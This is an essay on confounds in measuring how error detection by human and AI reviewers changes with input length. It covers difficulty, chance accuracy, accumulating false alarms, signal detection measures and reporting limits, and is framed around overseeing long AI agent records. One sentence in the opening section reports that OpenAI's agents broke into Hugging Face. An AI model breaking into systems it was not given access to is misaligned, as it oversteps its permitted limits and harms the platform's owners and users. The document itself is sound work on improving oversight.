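# Confounds in measuring how error detection changes with input length

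## What a length curve is and what else changes with length

A length curve shows how the share of errors a reviewer finds changes with the length of the work under review. The reviewer may be a person or an AI model. The work may be a report, a proof, a program or the record of an AI agent (a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line over many steps). Researchers draw these curves to judge whether checking that works on short material will also work on long material.

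Suppose a reviewer finds 90% of the errors in a set of two-page data analyses and 30% of the errors in a set of 200-step agent records. The drop shows that this reviewer, working in this way, missed a larger share of the errors in the second set. If the records resemble those the reviewer will see in practice, that is a good reason to be wary of relying on the reviewer for them. But the drop does not show that length caused the misses. The agent may have had a harder job than the analysts and made mistakes that are difficult to spot at any length. Or the reviewer may have had an hour for each item, regardless of its length. Someone who attributed the drop to length might cut the records into two-page pieces and find that the reviewer did no better.

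### Why oversight needs length curves

AI systems now produce more work than people can read in full. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which an agent had to research a machine-learning question and write a paper about it. The run generated almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), 89% of them in work that the main agent had passed to sub-agents. They point out that reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the volume of such records. Investigators had the same problem after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators drew on about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often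 unreliable.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) argues that ordinary users also stay responsible for work they delegate, even when there is too much of it to follow. Murray, writing for MIT Sloan, makes the same point about code, which companies often ship without fully checking it.

Length matters less when a computer can do the checking. Anthropic's Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean (DAPLab, 2026). Lean lets a computer verify every step, so nobody has to read all those lines to trust the proof. Research reports and travel budgets have no such checker, so a human or AI reader has to find the errors.

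Tests on short inputs are weak evidence of how well a reader will do on long ones. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists seven earlier benchmarks for AI judges, in which the average output runs from 94 to 446 tokens, less than a page. Applying such scores to a 13-million-token record means extrapolating by a factor of nearly 30,000, even from the longest of those averages. A length curve provides some measurements at lengths in between.

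### The basic terms

A *planted error* is a mistake that an experimenter or a model puts into a text on purpose. For the benchmark in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), AI models planted errors, such as a flipped sign in an equation, in copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Many of the other terms can also be illustrated with this benchmark.

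The *detection rate* is the share of errors present that the reviewer finds. The astrophysics papers contain 177 planted errors, so a reviewer who found 59 would have a detection rate of one third. This rate covers only planted errors, and real papers may also contain mistakes that nobody has counted.

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of error-free inputs, or parts of inputs, that the reviewer flags as wrong. A detection rate means little without it, because a reviewer who marks every paragraph as faulty will catch every error. To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues also give each reviewer a clean copy of every paper, with no planted errors. A clean copy may still contain mistakes from the original paper, so they check each complaint before counting it as false. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer tells faulty material from sound material, regardless of how readily the reviewer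 flags things in general. If two reviewers both catch eight of ten faulty reports, but one flags one of ten sound reports and the other flags six, the first has the higher sensitivity. *Prevalence* is the share of reviewed inputs that contain an error. Counting only planted errors, it is 75% in this benchmark, where 45 of the 60 copies in each field contain them.

A *natural error* is one that a person or model makes while trying to do the task properly. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed agent records with errors of this kind. In one, an agent planning a trip begins at step 73 to treat nightly lodging prices as totals for two nights. The mistake remains after later checks, although one of them leads to a correction elsewhere in the budget. Someone who reports that the lodging cost is wrong has detected the error. *Localisation* also requires identifying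 the place or step where the error occurs, in this case step 73.

*Salience* is how strongly an error stands out from the surrounding text, regardless of input length. Percentages that add up to more than 100 stand out, but a figure whose second decimal place differs between the abstract and the body does not. Zubeldia and colleagues put these examples at opposite ends of a severity scale that runs from subtle to blatant. However, severity is only a rough guide to salience. For example, their blatant citation error reverses the conclusion of a cited paper, which a reader who hasn't read that paper may not notice.

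*Filler* is material that an experimenter adds to lengthen an input without changing the error or the evidence needed to find it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, a study of problem-solving, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) insert essays or thousands of blank spaces between the facts of a short problem and the question about them. An experiment on review could put forty pages of unrelated correspondence after a faulty invoice.

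A *corrected twin* is a copy of the input in which the experimenter has corrected the error and changed nothing else. Many matched pairs don't meet this definition. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) pairs faulty and correct modules of hardware-design code. In one set, the faulty module is the correct one with a single operator changed, so the correct module is a true corrected twin. In most of the main set, the faulty module is a language model's failed attempt at the task. It has the same specification and connections as the correct module but different text, so a reviewer who accepts one and rejects the other may be reacting to something other than the bug.

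A *confound* is something that changes along with length and also affects detection, so a researcher can mistake its effect for that of length. Zhang and colleagues' records average 156 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When, an older collection. The collections also differ in subject matter, which is a possible confound, and in how the agents divide the work. Zhang and colleagues warn that a gap in scores between the collections "does not isolate a trajectory-length effect".

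### What tends to change when an input gets longer

Each row of the table gives one way a change can produce a false length effect or hide a real one. Most of the changes can do either, depending on the materials.

| What changes | Usual direction in longer inputs | How it can fake or hide a length effect |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Longer work often comes from harder tasks | Fakes: the reviewer misses errors because the subject is hard |
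| Number of claims to check | Rises | Fakes: a reviewer who reports only the ten most doubtful claims leaves out more real errors |
| Number of errors | Rises | Hides: the chance of catching at least one goes up even as the share found goes down |
| Kind of error | Fewer local slips, more errors that span sections or steps | Fakes: kinds that are hard to find at any length make up more of the total |
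| Position of the error | More errors lie far from the start, the end or the evidence | Fakes if reviewers neglect the middle; hides if the planted errors all sit on page one |
| Similar or conflicting content | More passages resemble the error or contradict one another | Fakes: the reviewer picks a lookalike, and might do so in a short text with as many lookalikes |
| Reviewer effort per page | Falls, especially under a fixed time limit | Fakes when reading becomes hurried; hides when long inputs get extra time or a better reviewer |

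The following example illustrates the row on the kind of error. A hypothetical reviewer catches 90% of arithmetic slips and 20% of misread sources, at every length. In the short inputs, 90% of the errors are slips and the rest are misread sources, so the overall detection rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%. In the long inputs, 20% of the errors are slips, and the rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%. The curve falls by 49 points even though length doesn't change how well the reviewer detects either kind of error.

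The number of errors can bias the curve in the other direction. Suppose short reports contain one error each and long reports contain four, and a reviewer has a 50% chance of catching any given error in a short report but a 20% chance in a long one. If the experimenter records only whether the reviewer caught at least one error, the score for short reports is 50%. If catches are independent, the score for long reports is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, so the curve rises even though the chance of catching each error has fallen by more than half.

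Several factors in the table tend to change together in real material. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that longer records of failed agent runs contain more errors, most of which did not decide the outcome. A reviewer looking for the decisive error therefore has more plausible wrong answers to choose from. Some requirements also apply only to long documents. Chen and colleagues mention consistency across sections, which doesn't apply to a two-paragraph answer because it has no sections.

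Difficulty is harder to separate from length. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026), a study of mathematics problems, raises the question of whether long problems are hard because of their length or because they tend to involve complex mathematics. As for effort, participants in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (2022) took longer over a ballot with 40 contests than over one with five, but not eight times as long. This doesn't prove that they read the long ballot less carefully, since some of the time on any ballot may go to getting started, but it shows why an experimenter should record the time rather than assume that it increases in proportion to length.

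### Two questions that a length curve can answer

A researcher may want to know what length alone does, with everything else fixed. Or the researcher may want to know how far detection falls on real long work, where everything changes together. Both are legitimate, and a little notation shows how they differ. Let d(L, x) be the detection rate at length L for errors and inputs with characteristics x, such as a certain difficulty, kind of error and position. The effect of length alone is the change in d when L grows and x stays the same. The curve for real work is an average:

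D(L) = Σ P(x | L) · d(L, x)

Here P(x | L) is the share of errors in real work of length L that have characteristics x, and the sum runs over all the combinations of characteristics that occur. D can fall because d falls, because the mix shifts towards errors that are harder to find, or for both reasons. In the example of slips and misread sources, only the mix shifted. The effect of length alone may also depend on x. Extra pages might make a subtle mistake much harder to find but not an obvious one, so an experimenter who holds x fixed has to report the value of x.

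Psychologists have argued over this choice for decades. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, contrast two approaches. In systematic design, the experimenter varies one or a few things and holds the rest constant or lets them vary at random. In representative design, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed, the experimenter samples cases from the environment with their natural combinations intact. Systematic design gives better grounds for a claim about cause, but sometimes tells the researcher less about whether the finding holds in other conditions. Brunswik objected that separating things that occur together in nature can produce cases that never occur. An example would be a 200-step agent record with one arithmetic slip and 199 correct but irrelevant steps. But natural sampling doesn't isolate the causes,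 so the researcher has to separate them statistically, which has its own problems.

The right comparison for a length curve depends on the question, as it does in medical trials. The James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* describes a trial that the statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch imagined in 1967, comparing radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy after 30 days of a sensitising drug. If the aim is to learn whether the drug strengthens the radiation, both groups should start radiotherapy on day 31, so that only the drug differs. If the aim is to learn which treatment to give, the patients without the drug should start at once, because in practice nobody would make them wait. Similarly, a length curve isolates the effect of length when it compares the same error, with the same evidence, in shorter and longer inputs. If the question is about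 real work, the comparison should be ordinary short work, with whatever errors it contains.

The answers also support different decisions. If length alone lowers detection, giving the reviewer shorter pieces should help, as long as each piece keeps the evidence relevant to it. If detection falls because the errors are harder, the reviewer needs more expertise or better tools, and splitting the record could make detection worse by separating a claim from the passage that refutes it. An overseer who only has to decide whether to trust a reviewer with next month's agent records needs the curve for real work, regardless of what causes its shape.

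Du and colleagues' experiment addresses the first question by keeping the problems fixed and adding filler. *TRAJDEBUG* addresses the second by grouping existing agent records by length and measuring how often models find the decisive error in each group. This comparison does not isolate length, because the longer records also contain more errors. An experimenter should therefore decide before collecting data whether the curve will describe the same errors in longer inputs or the errors that longer work actually contains, and should word the conclusion to match.

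## Choosing a measure of length and a score that mean the same at every length

After settling which question the curve should answer, an experimenter has to choose a unit of length for one axis and a score for the other. A record that is long in steps may be short in tokens, so the unit can change which inputs count as long. The choice of score matters even more, because several common scores rise or fall with length even when the reviewer reads every page equally well.

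### Units of length

Tokens are a suitable measure of length for AI reviewers, because a model can process only a limited number at once and the price of a review depends on the token count. But that count varies with the language and the software that splits the text. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (Domhan and Zhu, 2025) studied AI models that check translations, counting each source text and its translation together. Its shortest units, of one or a few sentences, averaged 88 tokens for English to Spanish and 129 for Japanese to Chinese. For human readers, words or pages are a better measure.

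Researchers usually measure agent records in steps, where a step is one action or message, but steps vary widely in size. If one agent takes 200 steps of 100 tokens each, and another takes 40 steps and opens a 5,000-token file at each one, the first record is five times as long in steps but a tenth as long in tokens. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Who&When collection, sorted agent logs into five bands, from 5–17 steps up to 93–130, and reported that accuracy fell as "context length" increased. Context length is measured in tokens, so supporting that claim also requires token counts.

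A third option is to count claims, meaning the statements or actions that could be wrong and that a reviewer would have to verify. Forty pages of raw sensor readings may support a single claim, while a one-page abstract may contain twenty. Of the three measures, this count is the closest to the reviewer's workload. But somebody has to do the counting, and two people will divide the same paragraph differently. The experimenter therefore needs a written rule for dividing text into claims, and a second person to apply it to a sample of inputs before anyone sees the results.

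The best unit of length depends on the suspected cause of the change in detection. Tokens make sense if the model may handle long contexts badly, steps if the reviewer may lose track of a chain of actions, and claims if there may be too much to verify. Tokens and steps are easy to record, so a study can report both, whichever unit it plots. It should also specify what the count includes, since tool outputs and the work of sub-agents can make up most of an agent record.

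### Finding at least one error

In the previous section's example, the score for long reports rose because they contained four errors each. The general formula is simple. If a reviewer has the same chance p of catching each error, and the catches are independent, the chance of catching at least one of k errors is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a reviewer has an independent chance p = 0.3 of catching each error, the chance of catching at least one is 30% with one error, 76% with four and 94% with eight. The chance of catching at least one error can therefore stay the same as reports get longer, even when p falls sharply. Suppose a reviewer catches at least one error in 30% of short reports, which contain one error each, and in 30% of long reports, which contain eight. Solving 1 − (1 − p)^8 = 0.3 for the long reports gives p ≈ 0.04, so the chance of catching any given error has dropped from 30% to about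 4%.

That calculation assumes that the reviewer catches each error independently, which is often false. A reviewer who skims some reports and studies others will catch several errors in one report and none in the next. In the extreme case, the reviewer catches either all the errors in a report or none, and a constant score of 30% means that detection hasn't changed. The at-least-one score alone can't distinguish these cases, so the experimenter has to record the outcome for each error. The detection rate per error then needs no correction for k. The at-least-one score is still worth reporting where a single confirmed error is enough to send the work back.

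### False alarms add up

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a reviewer wrongly flags something in 2% of sound 1,000-token passages, regardless of the input's total length, the chance of at least one false alarm is 2% for an input of 1,000 tokens, 18% for 10,000 and 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, for 50,000. Someone who scored whole inputs as "flagged" or "not flagged" would conclude that the reviewer becomes much more suspicious of long work, although the reviewer treats each passage the same way.

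These extra flags also inflate the apparent detection rate. If the reviewer finds the one real error half the time, the chance of at least one flag, right or wrong, in a 50,000-token input is 1 − 0.5 × 0.36, or about 82%, where 0.36 is the chance of no false flags. A scorer who gives credit for any flag on a faulty input will report 82% when the true rate is 50%. The scorer should therefore give credit only when the reviewer identifies the actual error. Even a verdict without false alarms can be right for the wrong reason, as some of the correct verdicts in Mahmud's RTLReviewBench were.

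Precision, the share of a reviewer's reports that are correct, also changes with length. With one error per input, the reviewer in this example makes on average 0.5 correct reports and 0.02 false ones in 1,000 tokens, for a precision of 96%. In 50,000 tokens, it makes on average 0.5 correct reports and 1 false one, and precision falls to 33%. Precision would stay constant only if the number of errors grew in proportion to the length.

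Some researchers instead give the proportion of reports that are wrong, which readers easily mistake for a false-alarm rate. Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, tested AI agents that play a video game and report its bugs. They call the proportion of wrong reports the false discovery rate, and point out that a false-alarm rate also requires a count of the occasions on which the agent could have raised a false alarm and did not. A game level without a planted bug does not by itself provide that count, because an agent might complain about thousands of things in it. For text, the experimenter can create the count by dividing error-free text into fixed units, such as claims or 1,000-token passages, and recording how many of them the reviewer flags.

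### Naming the faulty step

A random guess is less likely to be right in a longer record. If one of a record's T steps is faulty, a random guess finds it with probability 1/T, which is 10% in a ten-step record and 1% in a hundred-step record. A localisation score that falls from 20% to 11% over that range has stayed ten percentage points above chance.

The Who&When results show why accuracy should be compared with chance at each length. In one of Zhang, Yin and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o read each log in one go, with the correct answer to the agents' task available. It named the right step in 12.5% of the short logs, which have at most ten steps, and in 5.3% of the longer ones. They estimate that random guessing would score 19.1% on the short logs and 4.2% on the longer ones, so although the model's accuracy more than halved, it went from worse than chance to slightly better than chance. Their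 curve of accuracy across the five length bands makes no allowance for chance. It falls almost to zero in the longest band, but the accuracy of a random guess also falls, from between 6% and 20% in the shortest band to about 1% in the longest.

Raw scores are just as hard to compare across collections. On LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues report that the best of five existing methods names the exact step in 13.2% of records, about the same as GPT-4o's score on the short logs. In half of the LongRCA Bench records, at least 48 steps follow the faulty one, so a random guess in those records is right no more than about 2% of the time. The 13.2% is therefore probably well above chance, although the "right" step is a human judgement and annotators can differ on it.

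When records differ in length, chance accuracy is the average of 1/T over the records, where T is the number of steps in a record. This can be much larger than one divided by the average length. If half the records have 5 steps and half have 95, the average length is 50, but a random guess is right 10.5% of the time, not 2%.

Researchers often allow a tolerance, because a reviewer who points to step 71 when the error is at step 73 has still been useful. A tolerance of five steps either side covers most of a short record and little of a long one. If the guess and the error are both equally likely to fall anywhere, and the record is longer than the tolerance δ, the chance of a match is

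[T(2δ + 1) − δ(δ + 1)] / T²

With δ = 5, a random guess counts as correct 80% of the time in a ten-step record and 10.7% of the time in a hundred-step record. A reviewer who always names the middle step scores 100% on the ten-step record. Zhang, Yin and colleagues left their short logs out of the tolerance analysis for this reason, as did *FALAT* (2026), which describes a later method for finding the faulty step. That helps, but the remaining logs still range from 5 to 130 steps. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another benchmark of failed agent records, keeps the tolerance fixed across all experiments, which makes the test easier for shorter records. A tolerance of, say, 5% of the record keeps chance roughly constant, but a match in a 1,000-step record then leaves a person about a hundred steps to search, so neither a fixed nor a proportional tolerance is right for every purpose.

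Random guessing may also be too weak a comparison. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) scored a rule that always names the last step. On several sets of customer-service records it was right 67% to 96% of the time, mostly because the agents had given up and the labelling convention placed the error where they stopped. In failures where replaying the run could confirm which step was decisive, the best fixed-position rule did little better than chance. They recommend subtracting from a reviewer's accuracy the accuracy of the best rule among "always first", "always middle" and "always last". They choose the rule on a random half of the records and score it on the other half, so that choosing the rule doesn't inflate its score. For a length curve, the experimenter should do this separately in each length band, since the best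 rule may differ between short and long records.

The same paper shows how transcript length can distort results when reviewers judge only whether a run failed. A failed run had a longer transcript than a successful one 74% of the time among the airline tasks, but only 46% among the retail tasks. A reviewer who simply distrusted long transcripts would therefore look skilled on the airline tasks. Comparing faulty and sound inputs of the same length removes that advantage.

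### Separating caution from blindness

A reviewer can also miss more errors in long inputs because they demand stronger evidence before flagging anything. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of faulty reports and 20% of sound ones when the reports are short, and 60% and 8% when they are long. The detection rate has fallen by 20 points, but false alarms have also fallen by more than half, which would not happen if the reviewer had only become worse at spotting errors.

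Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, separates the two explanations. It assumes that each input gives the reviewer a certain amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty inputs give more on average, though the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags every input for which the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to the question of when language models act, gives the standard formulas:

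d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of faulty inputs that the reviewer flags, and F is the share of sound inputs flagged. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) ≈ 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average faulty input and the average sound one. The threshold, c, is zero when it is midway between the two averages and positive when the reviewer is reluctant to flag.

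For the short reports, d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. For the long ones, it is 0.25 − (−1.41) = 1.66. The reviewer tells faulty from sound reports almost equally well at both lengths, and only the threshold has moved, from c = 0 to c = 0.58. Changing the instructions or the penalty for false alarms would address this, because a more capable reviewer with the same threshold would still be reluctant to flag reports.

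*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a shift of this kind in AI reviewers, toward more suspicion. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The experimenters attached increasingly long and detailed accounts of how an assistant had supposedly checked its choice. Accuracy fell from 80% without an account to 70% with a detailed one, entirely because the models rejected more of the sound recommendations (60%, up from 39%). They flagged 99% of the faulty ones without an account and practically all of them with one, and d′ rose from 2.4 to 2.7. A curve of accuracy against length would have wrongly suggested that the models were losing track of the errors. The paper attributes the shift to the assistant's claims of having checked, since the longest accounts did not cause the most rejections. The evidence about sensitivity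 is thin, because the error was always in plain view and with almost no misses there was little room to see detection improve or decline.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, come closer to isolating length. They gave three models mathematical solutions to check after an exchange in which the model had audited and repaired a different solution. The exchange made the models more lenient for every combination of model and wording. Filler of the same length changed the false-alarm rate by only +1.6, −0.2 and −0.3 percentage points, so extra text alone did not explain the change. They detected no change in sensitivity (d′), but they explain that this is weak evidence of no change, because the standard error of d′ is twice that of the threshold (c) when faulty and sound inputs are separate samples. A study can therefore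 be large enough to detect a shift in threshold but too small to detect a fall in sensitivity of the same size.

d′ can change with length simply because the number of inputs does. It can't be calculated directly when a reviewer catches every error or raises no false alarms, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of inputs. With this correction, a reviewer who makes no mistakes gets a d′ of about 4.0 on 20 faulty and 20 sound inputs, but about 5.6 on 200 of each. Long inputs are expensive, so experimenters tend to use fewer of them, and sensitivity may appear to fall for that reason alone. Using the same number of inputs at each length prevents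 this.

The other problem is that d′ for whole inputs doesn't correct for the build-up of false alarms. The reviewer in the earlier example finds a real error half the time and wrongly flags 2% of passages. For inputs of 1,000 tokens, H is 51%, F is 2% and d′ is about 2.1. For 50,000 tokens, H is 82%, F is 64% and d′ is about 0.6. The verdict on the whole input has become less informative, which matters to anyone who acts on it, but the reviewer still judges each passage equally well. To show that, the experimenter has to calculate d′ from judgements about passages of a fixed size.

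### Limits on how much a reviewer reports

A reviewer may notice errors and leave them out of the reply. This is a particular risk with AI models, as Domhan and Zhu show most clearly. They took translations in which human annotators had already marked every error and presented them in three ways: segments of about 103 tokens, whole documents of about 507 tokens, and five-document groups of about 2,713 tokens. The errors and the human annotations stayed the same, so a reviewer unaffected by length would have reported the same total each time. All three models, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5, reported fewer errors when the units were longer.

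When Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked whole English-to-German documents, it wrote only about 300 tokens per document. When it checked the segments of the same document separately, its replies totaled about 1,000 tokens. Domhan and Zhu compared this with ordinary chatbot conversations, in which 99% of replies are shorter than 516 tokens, and suggest that models have difficulty producing lists much longer than their usual replies.

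The study's main remedy is to show the model the whole document but ask about one sentence at a time. This kept the number of reported errors much steadier across the three lengths, especially for GPT-4o. In long documents, the reported errors also matched the human annotations better, which suggests that the additional errors were not just false alarms. Showing the model examples of the same length as the test text barely helped, but training GPT-4o on about 43,000 annotated examples of mixed lengths did help. The one-sentence method cannot catch a sentence that the translator left out.

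The model recognised the errors when asked about one sentence with the whole document still in its context, so a long input does not by itself prevent recognition. This doesn't show whether the model had noticed the errors before, because asking about one sentence both shortens the list it must write and tells it where to look. Planting exactly one error in each input, whatever its length, can separate these explanations. A complete reply then needs only one entry, apart from any defects already in the text, so if detection still falls as inputs get longer, the length of the list is an unlikely cause. If a reviewer reports about five errors whether the input contains five or fifty, the limit is probably on how many it reports, not how many it notices.

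The three models date from 2024, and current ones may shorten their lists by a different amount. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) found a severe version of the same pattern in newer models that searched for bugs in 20 software projects. The reference list held 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers had later fixed, about 123 per project. Asked to audit a whole project in one session, Claude Sonnet 5 reported 86 bugs across all 20 projects and GPT-5.6 Luna reported 65. Even if every report had matched a different bug on the list, neither model could have found more than 3.5% of them, and both found less than 1%. When the work was divided into 740 sessions, each covering a small group of files, the two models found 5.3% and 5.8%. Short lists were not the only cause of the lower single-session results, because the models probably also did far more work in the divided audit, which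 cost about five times as much for Claude Sonnet 5 and eighteen times as much for GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Defects that nobody listed

The host text, in which an experimenter plants an error, usually has faults of its own. Many scoring rules count a correct report of one of these faults as a false alarm. Song (2026) is unusually open about this problem in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a study of whether AI models should check one another's work. The test used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. An automatic matcher counted every report that didn't match a planted error as false, including correct reports of defects that were already there, and nobody checked those reports by hand.

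Longer host texts contain more such defects, so this rule creates a length effect. Suppose there is one unlisted defect in every ten pages and a reviewer finds half of them. The rule then counts an average of 0.5 false alarms in a ten-page text and five in a hundred-page text, although all of them are real defects. A better reviewer, who finds nine in ten, gets a worse score. A longer host text can also lower the detection rate for planted errors, because a reviewer who lists only the ten most serious problems may fill the list with genuine defects and leave out the planted one.

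The problem is large in practice. In Paina and colleagues' study, less than 9% of the bugs that models reported matched the reference list, but a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of the unmatched reports as real bugs. The panel agreed with a human grader in 93% of the cases where both reached a verdict. Even careful checking of the host texts leaves some doubt. Mazaheri and Mazaheri used only solutions that human annotators had marked as entirely correct, and one of them examined 50 of the false alarms. The model was wrong in 41, but eight were defensible objections under a stricter reading, and one probably exposed a mistake by the annotators.

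Some researchers respond by not reporting precision. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of code review, omits it because an unmatched comment may still raise a valid concern. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which uses 100 errors planted in research papers, likewise measures only the share found. Omitting precision is honest, but it leaves no measure of false alarms to compare with the detection rate.

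Other studies check the reports that don't match a listed error. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI code reviewers, sorts comments into confirmed, plausible but unlisted, and fabricated, and doesn't penalise the plausible ones. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) looks for gaps in its answer key by finding complaints that at least three unrelated tools share, but warns that the tools may have a common bias. Maniar and Banatt gave an AI judge the game's source code and a list of the planted bugs, and had it mark each report as a planted bug, a real unplanted one, false or inconclusive. The agent based on GPT-6 Astra found 31 of the 48 planted bugs and 11 unplanted ones, and none of its reports proved false. Maniar and Banatt still calculated the detection rate from the planted bugs alone, because nobody knows how many others the game contains.

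Checking reports this way only helps a length curve if the judge is equally reliable at every length, and judging a complaint about page 3 of a long document may depend on something on page 180. Corrected twins avoid much of this difficulty. The experimenter takes the passage with the planted error and records how often the reviewer flags the correct version of it in the twin. Unlisted defects elsewhere in the text don't affect this false-alarm rate.

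The rule for matching reports to errors can also be more lenient at some lengths than at others. Song's matcher credits a report that cites the right line, or that names the right type of error and cites a line within five of it, even if the description is wrong. With five planted errors, up to 55 lines can be that close to an error. This may be all of a short program but is only about 5% of one with 1,100 lines, so vague reports get more undeserved credit in short files. A person should check a sample of matches at each length.

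### A recommended set of scores

The scores below assume that each faulty input has a corrected version of the same length and the experimenter uses the same number of inputs at every length.

| Score | How to calculate it | What it prevents or reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate per error | Planted errors that the reviewer correctly identifies, divided by planted errors present | Prevents a rise that comes only from having more errors to find |
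| False-alarm rate at matched passages | Share of corrected passages in the twins that the reviewer flags | Prevents false alarms from accumulating, and excludes unlisted defects elsewhere |
| Sensitivity and threshold | d′ and c, from the detection rate and the matched false-alarm rate | Separates a loss of ability from greater caution |
| False alarms per unit of sound text | Reports that a judge has checked and found wrong, per 1,000 tokens or per claim | Shows how much needless work the reviewer creates |
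| Localisation above chance | Accuracy minus that of the best rule that ignores the content, in each length band | Allows for guessing being easier in short records |
| Reports per reply | Average number of problems that the reviewer lists | Reveals a limit on reporting |
| Verdict on the whole input | Share of faulty inputs and share of sound inputs that the reviewer rejects | Shows what an overseer who sees only the verdict would experience |

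The whole-input verdict changes its meaning with length, so it can supplement the other scores but not replace them. The matched false-alarm rate is hard to estimate because a reviewer will rarely flag one particular sound passage in a long text. With 50 twins, the count of false alarms may well be zero at every length, and d′ will then depend heavily on the correction for extreme values. The experimenter can get a steadier estimate by choosing several sound passages in advance, the same number in every input, and recording how often the reviewer flags any of them. If the budget allows only two scores, the detection rate per error and this false-alarm rate are the best choice, because d′ and c can be calculated from them.

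## Separating length from task difficulty

Even a score that means the same thing at every length can fall as inputs get longer, because the longer inputs come from harder tasks. Harder problems take more steps to solve, and the mistakes people and models make on them are often harder for a reviewer to recognise. If an experimenter collects work of different lengths without controlling for difficulty, the longer work will therefore tend to be harder.

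### Why long work is often hard work

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024) documents the link between length and difficulty in mathematics. Twelve AI models wrote solutions to problems from four sets, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to Olympiad questions. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step, if any, in each of 3,400 solutions. Faulty solutions averaged 5.3 steps for the grade-school problems, compared with 8.9 and 8.6 in the two Olympiad-level sets. Within every set, faulty solutions were also longer than correct ones, by 0.2 to 1.2 steps on average. The models are old now, but harder problems still need longer solutions.

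These seemingly small differences in average length greatly change the mix of tasks. According to the paper's figures, about 31% of the faulty solutions with fewer than five steps come from the Olympiad-level sets, compared with about 80% of those with ten or more steps. Pooling the four sets and plotting detection against the number of steps would therefore largely compare easier mathematics with harder mathematics.

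Solutions to the harder problems were also harder to check, even for experts who had a reference solution. Among the faulty solutions kept in the benchmark, the first three annotators agreed on which step was wrong in 66.7% of the grade-school cases but only 47.8% of the cases in Omni-MATH, one of the Olympiad-level sets. The final answer was also less useful for detecting mistakes, because only 3% of the faulty grade-school solutions reached the right answer, compared with 34% of those in Omni-MATH. Comparing only final answers with the key would therefore miss about a third of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions, regardless of their length.

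### How a change in difficulty bends the curve

If task difficulty changes with input length, it distorts the detection curve, as the change in the kind of error did in the earlier example of slips and misread sources. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the errors in easy tasks and 40% of those in hard ones, regardless of length. If 80% of the short inputs are easy but only 20% of the long ones are, the detection rate falls from 72% for short inputs to 48% for long ones, even though length has no effect.

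Plotting easy and hard tasks separately would reveal the problem, because both lines would be flat. The combined curve drops by 0.6 × 40 = 24 points, because the share of hard tasks rises by 60 percentage points and the two detection rates are 40 points apart. The detection rate for the hardest tasks with short inputs gives a rough check on real data, because a change in the mix of tasks can't push the curve below it. If that rate is 40%, a long-input score of 20% would need another cause, which might be length. The check only works if the "hard" group contains tasks as hard as those in the long inputs.

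### What comparisons of existing records show

Zhang and colleagues ran five existing methods for finding the faulty step on both their LongRCA Bench and the older Who&When collection, using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The methods identified the exact faulty step in 30.4% to 36.4% of the Who&When records and in 2.8% to 13.2% of the LongRCA records. Differences between the collections other than length may account for part of this gap.

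Chance also explains part of the gap in accuracy between Who&When and LongRCA. Based on mean lengths of 22 and 156 steps, a random guess would be right about 4.5% of the time on Who&When and 0.6% on LongRCA. The Who&When estimate is too low because half the records have ten steps or fewer. Combining the earlier random-guess estimates for its short and longer logs gives about 14%. After subtracting chance, the methods score roughly 16 to 22 points on Who&When and 2 to 13 on LongRCA, so a smaller gap remains.

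The single "correct" step in the answer key is also less certain than it appears. When two annotators independently read the same LongRCA record, they blamed the same agent role 66.1% of the time and chose the same step 40.3% of the time. Their choices were within five steps of each other in 50.3% of cases and more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Experts settled the disagreements before release, and scoring the methods against individual annotators' choices instead of the final labels barely changed the results. But if annotators agree less on longer records, the best score a reviewer can expect also falls with length. Experimenters should therefore report agreement separately for each length band.

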